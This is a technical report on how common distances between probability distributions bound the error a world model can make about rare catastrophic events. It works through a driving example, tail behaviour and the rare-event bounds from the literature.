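# Rare catastrophes and the distances used to compare world models

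## World models, closeness and rare catastrophes

A world model is a learned predictor of how an environment will change, given its current state and an action taken in it. Engineers use world models to steer robots, train driving software and test systems before release, since a simulated crash hurts nobody. They usually call a model accurate when it is close to the real environment under some mathematical distance between probability distributions, but these distances treat rare events very differently. A model can count as close and still misstate the probability of a rare but ruinous outcome by a factor of a hundred. One can determine fairly exactly how large an error of this kind each distance permits and how the error affects decisions.

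The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) represents a world model as a probability distribution over the next state, observation and reward, given the current state and action. The *state* is a summary of the situation that is sufficient for predicting what comes next. For a car, that might be its position and speed, the road surface and the surrounding traffic. The *action* is what the car does now. P is the true distribution over what follows, and Q is the model's. Because Q depends on the action, it also covers actions nobody took, such as what would have happened if the car had turned left.

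The Waymo World Model is a current example (Waymo, 2026). Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and its model adapts Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, to driving. The model generates the camera and lidar (laser-ranging) data of a simulated drive, and engineers can change the driving inputs to see, for example, whether the car could safely have kept going where it yielded. It can also simulate events the fleet is very unlikely to record, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

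### Policies, costs and value

A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. Each step brings a reward or a cost, and a cost is only a reward with the sign reversed. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. That expected sum is the policy's *value*. In terms of costs, and starting from state s, it reads

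V(s) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

where c₀, c₁ and so on are the costs at successive steps and γ, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps an endless sum finite. It is equivalent to assuming that the process stops with probability 1 − γ at every step. It also shrinks a disaster that lies far ahead: with γ = 0.99, a crash 500 steps away enters the sum at less than one per cent of its cost.

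A planner uses the model to test candidate sequences of actions. It rolls each sequence forward from the current state through Q many times, averages the discounted costs and carries out the sequence with the lowest average. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, list two further uses. A policy can learn from simulated trips and then run without the model, though it keeps any biases those trips had. The model can also simulate and rank policies developed elsewhere. Using the same model for both is risky. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026), in *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a Stanford policy brief, give the example of a model that understates the risk of skidding in rain. A car trained in that model may learn to drive too fast and then score well when tested in it. They also judge that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for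 assessing a world model meant for safety-critical use.

### The form of a closeness guarantee

Since Q is not expected to equal P, a designer would like a theorem that decisions made with Q are nearly as good as decisions made with P whenever the distance between Q and P is below ε. The best-known results of this type, called *simulation lemmas*, bound the error in a policy's value in terms of the model's error over a single step. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) presents as standard a version that uses total variation, one of the distances listed below.

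A bound on the error in a model's cost estimates also bounds the loss from planning with that model. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the argument for rewards, and it works the same way for costs. Suppose that for every policy the model's estimate of expected cost is within δ of the truth, and that the planner chooses the policy with the lowest expected cost in the model. The chosen policy's real cost is at most its model cost plus δ. Its model cost is no higher than that of the truly best policy, whose model cost is at most its own real cost plus δ. The chosen policy's real cost therefore exceeds the best policy's by at most 2δ.

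The argument is sound, but the strength of the guarantee depends on how small δ is in the units that matter. Lobel and Parr assume rewards between 0 and 1, a common convention that is harmless unless one outcome is a million times worse than the rest. *Position* (2025), which calls for an "antifragile" approach to AI safety, describes the opposite of such a guarantee. It defines a black swan event in terms of a policy that is near-optimal in the model but has a very different value in the real world.

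The "distance" in such a theorem can be any of the following. An *event* here means any set of outcomes.

- Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event.
- Forward Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of P/Q over what really happens, and the usual way of training on data pushes it down.
- Reverse KL divergence averages the logarithm of Q/P over what the model generates.
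- Chi-square and Rényi divergences average powers of the ratio P/Q, so that large ratios weigh more heavily than they do in KL.
- The log-ratio distance is the largest relative error on any event, measured on a logarithmic scale, however rare the event.
- Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability must travel to turn Q into P, so it depends on how far apart the outcomes lie.

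### A crash with probability one in a million

Suppose a vehicle trip has a loss of 0 if it is ordinary and 1,000,000 if it ends in a crash. Let A be the crash, p its true probability and q its probability in the model. If q is one in a million, the model's expected loss is 0.000001 × 1,000,000 = 1. The error in the model's expected loss is 1,000,000 × |p − q|.

| True probability p | Absolute error in probability | True expected cost |
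|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.000009 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.000099 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000999 | 1,000 |

The planner can also choose a slower road, which has no crash risk but a certain loss of 5 from the extra time. It compares an expected loss of 1 on the fast road with 5 on the slow one, and takes the fast road. If p is really one in 10,000, it has accepted an expected loss of 100 to save 5, because of an error in the fourth decimal place. The same absolute error about an everyday nuisance would hardly matter. Mistaking a 20 per cent chance of a delay with a loss of 10 for a 20.01 per cent chance changes the expected loss by 0.001.

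The error is also lopsided. If the model overstates the crash risk, the worst case is that p is zero, and then the model is off by 1. If it understates the risk, it can be off by hundreds or thousands. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make a related point about scientific estimates of disaster. A report that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion gives the probability on condition that its argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

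Pr(catastrophe) = Pr(catastrophe | sound) × Pr(sound) + Pr(catastrophe | flawed) × Pr(flawed)

If the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand, the total chance of catastrophe is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Ord and colleagues accept that extra uncertainty can in general lower an estimate as easily as raise it, but when the estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher.

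The same calculation applies to the vehicle. If the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being badly wrong about crashes, and in that case one trip in a hundred ends in a crash, the expected loss rises from 1 to about 11 and the slow road becomes the better choice. One in a thousand does not seem too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones get. Papers are a loose proxy for learned simulators, but it would be odd to assume that the simulators have fewer hidden faults.

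The same arithmetic applies to formal safety proofs. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose AI systems that carry a proof of safe behaviour relative to a world model. They state that the guarantee must account for the model's uncertainty. In a simple case, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, then a policy that provably meets its specification in the model meets it in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and n is 1,000, the bound is about 0.999. This still allows a violation probability of nearly one in a thousand, so if a violation means a crash with a loss of one million, the expected loss could be up to about 1,000.

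### Tails, light and heavy

The *tail* of a distribution is the region of its extreme values. For a cost X, the important property of the tail is how quickly the probability that X exceeds x falls as x grows. If X is exponentially distributed with mean 1, that probability is e⁻ˣ, which is about one in 22,000 at x = 10 and about one in 500 million at x = 20. If the probability is instead 1/x², it is one in 100 at x = 10 and one in 400 at x = 20.

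The second kind of cost has a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Formally, if X is the cost, the average of e^(tX) is infinite for every positive t. For practically all the heavy-tailed distributions in common use, when the total over many independent trials is very large, one enormous loss most likely accounts for nearly all of it. A record of moderate losses is then a poor guide to the total. Even the average cost can be infinite, as it is when the probability of exceeding x falls only as 1/x.

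The vehicle example has a rare extreme loss but no heavy tail, because no loss exceeds 1,000,000. Some guarantees are possible only with such a bound.

### Three ways to lose a catastrophe

A planner can ignore the crash because the distance gives it very little weight, because the data don't include it, or because its effect is lost when the objective averages over outcomes. These problems require very different fixes, even though they may lead to the same outcome on the road.

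Suppose P and Q agree on everything except the crash, with p at one in 10,000 and q at one in a million. Their total variation distance is 0.000099. A developer tuning the model to reduce that distance would gain more by correcting a slight misjudgement about traffic lights. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) reports an experiment in which an important error likewise had little effect on measures of accuracy. Language models wrote the rules of board games as program code, and a search program used that code to plan its moves. One game had a tie-break rule that decided 2.5 per cent of randomly played games but about half of competently played ones. A model without the rule could score 100 per cent on a check against random games, and it agreed with the true game on at least 98 per cent of the states that its planner visited. The planner using it won 40.4 per cent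 of 4,800 games, compared with 49.5 per cent in an equal contest. Losing a board game is not a catastrophe, and 2.5 per cent is not very rare. But in graver cases too, an average over states hardly changes when the model is wrong about only a few states, even if those states decide the result.

Missing data are a separate problem, because even a severe distance can't help if the event is absent from the data. If an event has probability r in each of N independent samples, the chance that all of them miss it is (1 − r)ᴺ. This chance is 8 per cent for the tie-break rule and 100 random games, and 37 per cent for a one-in-a-million crash and a million recorded trips. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) points out that no learner can infer the event from a sample that lacks it.

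More data alone may not help, because the data was collected under a different policy from the planner's. Wang and colleagues stress that the gap concerns the consequences of actions. A dataset may hold many views of an icy bend but almost no record of taking it fast. The planner must then extrapolate, and because it selects the action with the best predicted outcome, it tends to choose actions for which the extrapolation is too optimistic. Aguilar Martín built a small game, Beacon, to isolate this effect. A model with a faulty routine for inferring hidden information passed a check of 2,000 random games with no mismatches, then lost every game it played. Replacing one of the 2,000 games with one played by a trusted planner exposed the fault.

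Generating rare scenes artificially, as Waymo does, partly addresses the problem by letting engineers test how the car behaves in a tornado. But a simulator that can produce a tornado on request may not necessarily give tornadoes the right probability, and expected cost depends on that probability.

Minimising expected cost can fail to rule out a rare catastrophe even when Q equals P. A policy that costs exactly 1 on every trip has the same expected cost as one that costs nothing on 999,999 trips in a million and 1,000,000 on the remaining one. A planner that minimises expected cost ranks the two equally, but many passengers would not. Wang and colleagues note that a planner can stay within a budget for average cost while permitting a small set of severe violations. They distinguish this from omitting a hazard from the cost function, an error that better predictions cannot correct.

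Optimisation researchers have begun to include rare events in the objective. *Safe Start* (2026) treats problems that balance average performance against a term for extreme risk, or that cap the probability of a disastrous event. Such a cap stops good average performance from outweighing the rare event, but it does not correct a wrong q. If the model puts the crash rate at one in a million trips, the car meets a limit of one in 100,000 inside the model, even if the real car crashes once in 10,000.

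## How far a rare event's probability can be wrong at a fixed distance

If a model is within ε of the truth, how far the real crash rate p can exceed the model's rate q depends mostly on the distance used. If q is one in a million and ε is 0.01, the largest possible p ranges from 1.01 in a million to one in ten.

### The formulas

Let x be a possible outcome of one trip, with probability P(x) in reality and Q(x) in the model. For continuous outcomes, densities replace probabilities and integrals replace sums. All logarithms are natural. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) compares ten ways of measuring the gap between two distributions, including most of the formulas below. The Rényi formula follows *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012).

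- Total variation: TV(P, Q) = max over events E of |P(E) − Q(E)| = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|
- Forward KL: KL(P||Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))
- Reverse KL: KL(Q||P) = Σ Q(x) log(Q(x)/P(x))
- Chi-square: χ²(P||Q) = Σ (P(x) − Q(x))² / Q(x)
- Rényi divergence of order α: D_α(P||Q) = (1/(α − 1)) log Σ P(x)ᵅ Q(x)¹⁻ᵅ
- Log-ratio distance: max over events E of |log(P(E)/Q(E))|
- Wasserstein-1: W(P, Q) = min E[d(X, Y)], where X follows Q, Y follows P, and d(x, y) is the distance between two outcomes

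The minimum in the last line is over all ways of pairing model outcomes with real ones, and each pairing is a plan for moving probability from Q's outcomes to P's. Total variation is the smallest probability, over the same pairings, that X and Y differ, so it measures how much probability has to move but not how far.

The order α of a Rényi divergence sets how heavily large values of P/Q count, and the divergence never falls as α rises. As α approaches 1 from below, the divergence becomes forward KL. At α = 2 it equals log(1 + χ²), which is close to χ² when χ² is small. As α goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio P(E)/Q(E) over all events, which is the half of the log-ratio distance that limits how far Q can understate a risk.

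The meaning of a stated ε depends on the convention used to define the distance. Van Erven and Harremoës omit the factor ½ from total variation, as does *On Relations Between the Relative Entropy and χ²-Divergence, Generalizations and Applications* (2020), so a distance of 0.01 in their units is 0.005 in the units used here.

### From a whole trip to crash or no crash

The possible outcomes of a trip fall into two groups, A (crash) and not-A. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that merging outcomes into groups cannot increase a Rényi divergence of any order. This covers KL, which is the order-1 divergence, and chi-square, which is an increasing function of the order-2 divergence. For total variation and the log-ratio distance, the same result follows from the definitions. So if the full distributions are within ε of each other, the pairs (p, 1 − p) and (q, 1 − q) are too, which limits how large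 p can be.

The ceiling is exact: it cannot be lowered without extra assumptions about P. Multiplying the model Q's probability for every crash outcome by p/q, and its probability for every ordinary outcome by (1 − p)/(1 − q), gives a possible true distribution that differs from Q only in how often crashes happen. Its distance from Q is exactly the two-outcome value.

Total variation, both KL divergences and chi-square are all sums of the form Σ Q(x) f(P(x)/Q(x)) for some function f. With two outcomes, the sum is

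q f(p/q) + (1 − q) f((1 − p)/(1 − q))

where f(t) is |t − 1|/2 for total variation, t log t for forward KL, −log t for reverse KL and (t − 1)² for chi-square. The first term is the crash's contribution, and it carries the tiny factor q. A large error in the ratio p/q can make up for that factor only if f grows fast. This explains most of the differences that follow.

### The largest crash rate at each distance

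In total variation, the two-outcome distance is |p − q|, so the largest p is q + ε. When the model's estimate q is small compared with ε, it hardly affects this limit. With an ε of 0.01, a crash could happen about once in every hundred trips whether q is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

For reverse KL the largest p solves

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = ε

The first term is negative whenever p exceeds q, so understating the crash lowers the crash's contribution to the distance. Only the term for ordinary trips limits p, because their total probability must shrink from 1 − q to 1 − p. As q goes to zero, the solution tends to 1 − e⁻ᵋ, which is nearly ε when ε is small. At q = 0.000001 and ε = 0.01, it is about 0.00996, almost as loose a limit as total variation gives.

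Forward KL reverses the roles:

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) = ε

This equation has no simple closed solution, but the approximation p = ε/(log(p/q) − 1) can be solved by repetition. Starting from p = 0.001 on the right-hand side, it gives 0.00169, then 0.00155, then 0.00158, and settles at 0.00157, the same figure as the full equation gives. The simpler approximation p ≈ ε/log(1/q) gives 0.00072, less than half the correct value. It takes the distance per unit of p to be log(1/q) = 13.8, but the actual figure is log(p/q), about 7.4, minus roughly 1 for the ordinary trips.

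The logarithm in forward KL lowers the largest possible p only slightly as the model's estimate shrinks. If the estimate is a thousand times lower, at one in a billion, the largest p falls to 0.00079, so the true rate could be almost 800,000 times the model's.

For chi-square the two terms combine into (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)), and the largest p is

q + √(ε q(1 − q))

or about 0.000101 in the example. The allowance now shrinks with q, though only as its square root. At q of one in a billion the ceiling on p is about 3.2 in a million, which is some 3,200 times q, whereas at one in a million it is 101 times q. Higher Rényi orders come closer to keeping p in proportion to q. For a fixed order α above 1 the ceiling falls roughly as q raised to the power 1 − 1/α, so at order 10 it falls as q to the power 0.9, and in the example it is about 3.1 in a million.

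The log-ratio distance gives p = q e^ε, which is about 1.01q at any q when ε = 0.01. It is the only distance on the list for which the permitted relative error does not depend on how rare the event is.

Under Wasserstein distance, the possible error in the crash probability depends on how far crashes are from ordinary outcomes. If every ordinary outcome is at distance d from the nearest crash, raising the crash probability from q to p means moving a mass of p − q over a distance of d. At a Wasserstein distance of ε, the largest possible p is therefore q + ε/d, capped at 1.

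The table collects these results for q = 0.000001. The third column gives the fast road's expected loss at the largest p, compared with 1 under the model. The last column gives the largest ε that keeps p at or below five in a million, the probability at which the fast road's expected loss equals the certain loss of 5 on the slow road.

| Distance | Largest p at ε = 0.01 | Largest expected cost | ε that keeps p ≤ 0.000005 |
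|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.010001 | 10,001 | 0.000004 |
| Reverse KL | 0.00996 | 9,960 | 0.0000024 |
| Forward KL | 0.00157 | 1,572 | 0.000004 |
| Chi-square | 0.000101 | 101 | 0.000016 |
| Rényi, order 10 | 0.0000031 | 3.1 | 0.26 |
| Log-ratio | 0.00000101 | 1.01 | 1.6 |
| Wasserstein, d = 10 | 0.001001 | 1,001 | 0.00004 |
| Wasserstein, d = 0.1 | 0.100001 | 100,001 | 0.0000004 |

At ε = 0.01, only the log-ratio distance and the order-10 Rényi divergence justify taking the fast road. The last column is perhaps more useful to a designer. It shows that total variation, KL and chi-square can also justify the fast road in principle, but only if ε is of the same order as q. An accuracy target chosen for ordinary traffic will therefore be thousands of times too lax.

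Ratio-based distances seem to limit the error in a rare event's probability far better, but saying that a model's ratio-based distance is small is a much stronger claim, and someone has to establish it. For an event that happens once in a million trips, checking the ratio from recorded trips alone takes many millions of trips.

Converting one distance into another gives looser bounds. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) lists the standard inequalities, including KL(P||Q) ≥ 2 TV². A developer who knows that forward KL is at most 0.01 can conclude that total variation is at most 0.071 and hence that p is at most about 0.071. This bound is 45 times looser than the 0.00157 obtained directly from KL. In the other direction, the guide bounds KL above by (2/η) TV², where η is the smallest probability that the model gives to any outcome.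 If η is one in a million and total variation is 0.01, this bound is 200, while the actual forward KL in the two-outcome case is about 0.08.

### Near misses and Wasserstein distance

The formula q + ε/d unrealistically assumes that all ordinary trips are equally far from a crash. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) solves the general problem. In the worst case within the allowed distance, the nearest misses become crashes first, followed by trips progressively farther from a crash, until the changes use up ε. Unless many outcomes lie at exactly the cut-off distance u, the largest p is the model's probability that a trip crashes or comes within u of a crash. Here u is set so that the distance to a crash, averaged over all trips with those farther than u counted as zero, equals ε.

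As a crude example, suppose d is the clearance in metres between the car and the nearest obstacle, and in the model the smallest clearance on a trip is spread evenly between 0 and 10 metres. A fraction u/10 of trips come within u metres of an obstacle, at an average distance of u/2. The product of these is u²/20, which equals the ε of 0.01 when u is about 0.45 metres. The largest p is then about 0.045, and the expected cost could be 45,000. If every trip in the model kept 10 metres clear, the same ε would allow a p of only 0.001.

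A distant outcome can keep Wasserstein distance large even when its probability is small. Gibbs and Su repeat an example in which one distribution puts probability 1/n on the point n and the rest on zero, while another puts all its probability on zero. As n grows, the total variation distance between them falls as 1/n, but the Wasserstein distance stays at 1 because a mass of 1/n has to move a distance of n.

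This suggests measuring the distance between two trips by the difference in their costs. The crash then lies 1,000,000 away from an ordinary trip, and the largest p at ε = 0.01 is 1.01 in a million. More generally, Wasserstein distance equals the largest gap in expectation over all functions that change no faster than d does, so with this choice of d the error in expected cost is at most ε. But the model must then be very accurate, because an error of one crash in a hundred million trips is enough to produce a distance of 0.01. Distances between camera images or vehicle positions are easier to work with, but by those measures a car that stops just short of a pedestrian is close to one that hits the pedestrian.

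### Whether the comparison is fair

The same ε does not represent the same uncertainty in every row of the table. Total variation cannot exceed 1, whereas chi-square has no upper limit, and a modeller who switched from total variation to chi-square would probably need a larger ε to cover the same doubts. A fairer comparison would start from the same doubts and choose the ε that covers them under each distance.

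Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024), in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, do this for a problem from control engineering. They start with 25 normal distributions as candidates for the truth, with means between −1 and 1 and standard deviations between 1 and 2. For each distance measure, they search for the central normal distribution that needs the smallest radius to include all 25. They then require the true probability of breaking a constraint to be at most 1 per cent, and calculate how low the probability must be in the central model to guarantee this.

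With a bound on the ratio P/Q, the designer may permit a violation probability of up to 0.49 per cent in the model, because the smallest ratio bound that covers all the candidates is 2.05, and 1 per cent divided by 2.05 is 0.49 per cent. With chi-square, the limit is 0.03 per cent. With total variation, KL and Hellinger distance (a measure based on the square roots of probabilities), it is effectively zero, so the designer may permit no violations in the model. The total variation radius is 0.24, and subtracting 24 percentage points from 1 per cent gives a negative number. The KL radius is 0.19, and the two-outcome formula for forward KL gives a limit of about two in a hundred billion.

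So the ranking in the table holds when each distance has to cover the same set of candidates. But the ratio bound requires a wider central model, because the ratio stays finite only if the central model's tail is at least as wide as every candidate's. Heinlein and colleagues end up with a central standard deviation of 2.03, against 1.48 to 1.75 for the other distances. A controller built on such a wide model will also be cautious about everyday variation. The other distances are less restrictive for risk limits above about 40 per cent, but few safety engineers work with limits that high.

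*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), a review of methods for making decisions when the probability distribution is uncertain, reports that keeping an event's probability below a limit for every distribution within a given divergence of the model is equivalent to keeping the model's own probability below a stricter limit. The stricter limit has a closed form for total variation, and the review describes a simple numerical search for the general case.

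A second complaint about the table, which has some merit, is that its worst cases are contrived, because real modelling errors tend to shift or stretch a distribution rather than add a lump of crashes and leave everything else alone. Suppose a crash happens when some quantity, such as the car's speed on entering a bend, exceeds a threshold, and that this quantity is normally distributed both in the model and in reality. A crash rate of one in a million puts the threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the model's mean. If the true mean is higher by m standard deviations, forward KL is m²/2, so an ε of 0.01 allows a shift of 0.14, which raises the true crash rate to about two in a million. If the mean is right but the true spread is wider, the same ε allows a standard deviation 10 per cent larger, which raises the crash rate to about eight in a million. Both rates are far below the worst case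 of 1,572 in a million.

These figures are reassuring only if the model's distribution has the right shape. Van Erven and Harremoës give a pair of distributions that differ in shape: the truth has density e^(−2|x|), and the model is a standard normal. The forward KL between them is only 0.17, but every Rényi divergence of order above 1 is infinite. The true probability of a value beyond 6 in either direction is about six in a million, but under the model it is about two in a billion. For values beyond 10, the true probability is more than a hundred trillion times the model's.

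The lump of extra crashes is also fairly realistic. A simulator that leaves out black ice can reproduce everyday driving perfectly and still miss the crashes that ice causes, which have little to do with the rest of the distribution. The worst-case calculation describes this kind of error. In the normal example, the modeller has thought of every hazard but estimated some of them slightly wrong.

### The price of leaving the crash out

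Suppose the model gives the crash no probability at all, while the true rate is p. The omission adds p to the total variation distance and log(1/(1 − p)), which is very nearly p when p is small, to the reverse KL. If the crash happens once in 10,000 trips, each of these distances grows by about 0.0001, a hundredth of the ε in the table, while the model leaves out an expected cost of 100 per trip. The omission adds p × d to the Wasserstein distance, which is 0.001 at d = 10 and 0.00001 at d = 0.1 for the same crash.

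If a model assigns probability zero to an event whose true probability is p, forward KL is infinite, because the formula contains p log(p/0). Chi-square, the log-ratio distance and every Rényi divergence of order 1 or higher are also infinite. Rényi divergences of order below 1 stay finite, like total variation, and at order ½ the divergence is again about p.

An infinite penalty for calling a possible event impossible sounds like strong protection, but it applies at zero and almost nowhere else. If the model understates the crash by a factor of k, forward KL is approximately

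p (log k − 1 + 1/k)

For k = 100 this comes to 3.6p. The table compares that error with outright omission.

| Distance | Model gives the crash probability 0 | Model gives it p/100 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | p | 0.99p |
| Reverse KL | about p | about 0.94p |
| Forward KL | infinite | about 3.6p |
| Chi-square | infinite | about 98p |
| Log-ratio | infinite | 4.6, whatever p is |
| Wasserstein | p × d | 0.99p × d |

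If p is one in 10,000, understating it a hundredfold gives a forward KL of 0.00036. A developer whose model omits crashes can avoid the infinite penalty by giving them a probability of one in a trillion, which brings the forward KL to 0.0017. For this error alone to reach an ε of 0.01, the model would have to put the crash probability at about 10⁻⁴⁸, which is equivalent to zero for a planner that compares expected losses.

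Chi-square is much stricter. It gives a hundredfold understatement of p a distance of 98p, which is almost the whole ε of 0.01 when p is one in 10,000. But this distance is still proportional to p, so if the crash happens once in ten million trips, the same error gives a distance of 0.00001. Only the log-ratio distance gives the error the same value however rare the event is.

An infinite distance can do harm if the planner uses the distance to decide which possible true distributions P to prepare for. Suppose the model gives crashes a probability of q = 0, and the planner prepares for every P within a forward KL of ε. Every P in which crashes are possible is infinitely far from the model, so the planner doesn't prepare for crashes at all. Chi-square and the log-ratio distance have the same effect. With total variation, the planner would prepare for crash rates of up to 0.01, and with Wasserstein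 distance, for rates of up to ε/d.

Blanchet and Murthy make a closely related objection that two distributions can produce the same samples with high probability and still be infinitely far apart in KL, so a set of nearby distributions may exclude truths that no realistic amount of data could rule out. They instead use transport distances such as Wasserstein, which do not require the model to allow for every possible outcome. Heinlein and colleagues assume that anything possible in reality is possible in the model. They point out that the designer chooses the central model and can pick one that is wide enough, which is sensible advice for hazards the designer has thought of.

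### Bounds designed for rare events

All the ceilings so far depend only on the distance. Two related works study what more can be said about a rare event when more is known about the ratio P/Q. Both write P for the model and Q for the truth and divide the Rényi divergence by α, but the formulas below use this report's notation.

Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, bound the difference between log p and log q. For the upper bound, their result amounts to

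p ≤ (q × exp(D_α(P||Q)))^(1 − 1/α)

for every order α above 1, and one may take whichever order gives the smallest value. The inequality is easy to check from the two-outcome formula. The sum inside the Rényi divergence has one term for the crash and one for ordinary trips, and leaving out the second gives pᵅ q¹⁻ᵅ ≤ exp((α − 1) D_α). Solving for p gives the bound.

The bound is loose at low orders because it leaves out the ordinary trips. If D₂ is 0.01 and q is one in a million, it gives p ≤ 0.001, ten times the exact ceiling of about 0.0001. At order 10 with the same divergence, it gives four in a million, while the exact ceiling is 3.1 in a million. As the order goes to infinity, the bound becomes q times the largest ratio, which Dupuis and colleagues call a much cruder bound when the other orders are also known. Choosing the order to suit the event gives a tighter bound, and rarer events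 generally need higher orders.

They also state when the upper bound says anything at all. It is informative only if

KL(P||Q) / log(1/q) < 1

and otherwise it reduces to the statement that p is at most 1. An observation by van Erven and Harremoës shows why. Imagine a truth in which every trip ends in a crash and the crashes are distributed just as they are in the model. Its divergence from the model is exactly log(1/q), in KL and in every other Rényi order. If the allowed divergence is that large, certain disaster is among the permitted truths.

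For q of one in a million the threshold is 13.8, so a KL of 0.01 is well below it. But meeting this condition only ensures that the bound on p is below 1, and a KL of 0.01 by itself still permits a p of 0.00157. The condition is more useful as a warning about models of long and complicated processes, whose total divergence can reach many units even when each part of the model looks accurate.

Most of the paper concerns small errors in a model's parameters. Dupuis and colleagues look at the rate at which log q changes as a parameter changes, in other words at the relative error in the crash probability per unit of parameter error. The usual bound on such a rate uses the Fisher information, a measure of how quickly the whole distribution changes with the parameter. For rare events this bound grows as 1/√q and is, in their judgment, rather useless. They replace it with the smallest value, over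 α > 0, of

(H(α) + log(1/q)) / α

where H(α) is the logarithm of the average of e^(αS), and S is the rate at which the log-density of an outcome changes with the parameter.

In the earlier example of the bend, the parameter is the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, so the Fisher information is 1 and H(α) is α²/2. When q is one in a million, the usual bound on the rate is about 1,000, while the new bound is √(2 log(1/q)), or 5.3. The true rate is 4.95. An error of 0.01 in the mean therefore changes the crash probability by about 5 per cent, and the new bound gives nearly the same figure without simulating a crash. The new bound holds for every event at least as likely as the chosen threshold, so one calculation covers many kinds of accident, but it assumes that the parametric family is right.

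Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, compare KL-based bounds with Rényi-based ones. Bounding forward KL is enough for ordinary quantities, such as the mean journey time. But forward KL is an average of log(P/Q), and a rare event can lie in a small region that adds little to that average even though P/Q is enormous there. Bounding the Rényi divergences over a range of orders controls all the moments of log(P/Q), including the behaviour of its extreme values. In their plots, each Rényi-based bound is tighter than the KL bound for events rarer than some crossover point, and looser for typical events. Since computing both adds little work, they recommend taking the smaller.

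Birrell and colleagues use, among other settings, a log-ratio of at most 1 and a KL of at most ½, which illustrate where such a crossover can lie. The log-ratio limit alone gives p ≤ 2.72q. The KL limit, through the two-outcome equation, gives p ≤ 0.05 when q is one in a million, which is far looser than the log-ratio limit of 2.7 in a million. At q = 0.5 the KL limit is tighter, since it gives p ≤ 0.95 while 2.72q exceeds 1 and so doesn't restrict p. The two bounds are equal at q of about 0.28, so in this case the log-ratio limit is tighter even for events that are not very rare.

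The comparison somewhat favors the Rényi bounds, because they assume more. Every true distribution that meets the Rényi conditions also meets the corresponding KL condition, but the reverse does not hold. Birrell and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of obtaining the extra information with the recorded lifetimes of 124 lithium-ion batteries, very few of which failed early. The classical ways of controlling all the moments require an upper limit on P/Q. Birrell and colleagues call this requirement untenable in many cases, since it rules out a true tail that falls more slowly than the model's.

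They propose that the analyst specify how quickly large values of P/Q become rare under the model, for instance by a power law, and then calculate the worst probability consistent with that choice. They call this a stress test, which seems right because the result shows what would follow if the tail were wrong in the specified way, but the analyst cannot tell from the 124 batteries whether it is. The method also shares a limitation with every distance based on ratios alone. Rényi divergences depend only on how the values of P/Q are distributed, so an error about batteries that fail on the first day can count as much as an error about batteries that last unusually long.

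## Losses with no upper limit

In the running example, a crash causes a loss of 1,000,000 and never more, which limits the harm that an error in the crash's probability can do. Many kinds of damage have no obvious upper limit. Insurers model fire claims, and engineers model wind speeds, with distributions that give some probability to every size. With losses like these, a model can be very close to the truth and have a modest expected loss while the true expected loss is infinite. Whether that can happen depends on which distance is used and on the model's tail.

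### The tail index

Let C be the loss. In the standard heavy-tailed case, the probability that C exceeds x falls roughly as x⁻ᵝ, up to a factor that changes more slowly than any power of x, such as a logarithm. The exponent β is the *tail index*, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. The average of Cᵏ is finite if k is below β and infinite if k is above it. So the mean and variance are both finite if β is above 2, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite if β is between 1 and 2, and the mean is infinite if β is below 1.

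For example, suppose the model has Q(C > x) = x⁻³ for every x above 1. C then has mean 1.5 and variance 0.75, but the average of C³ is infinite. A loss above 100 has a probability of one in a million.

### What a small KL divergence allows

Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On Distributionally Robust Extreme Value Analysis*, study the tails of all the distributions within a given divergence of a model. For forward KL they prove that the neighbourhood, however small its radius, contains a distribution P with

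P(C > x) ≥ c / (log Q(C > x))²

for some constant c and all large x. In the example, log Q(C > x) is −3 log x, so this tail falls only as 1/log² x. That is slower than any power of x, and the mean is infinite.

Mixing a small amount of another distribution into the model adds little KL divergence. Suppose reality follows a distribution R on a small fraction a of trips and the model Q on the rest, where KL(R||Q) is finite. Because KL is convex, the mixture's divergence from the model is at most a × KL(R||Q), which falls below any ε > 0 when a is small enough. The mixture's far tail is still at least a times the tail of R.

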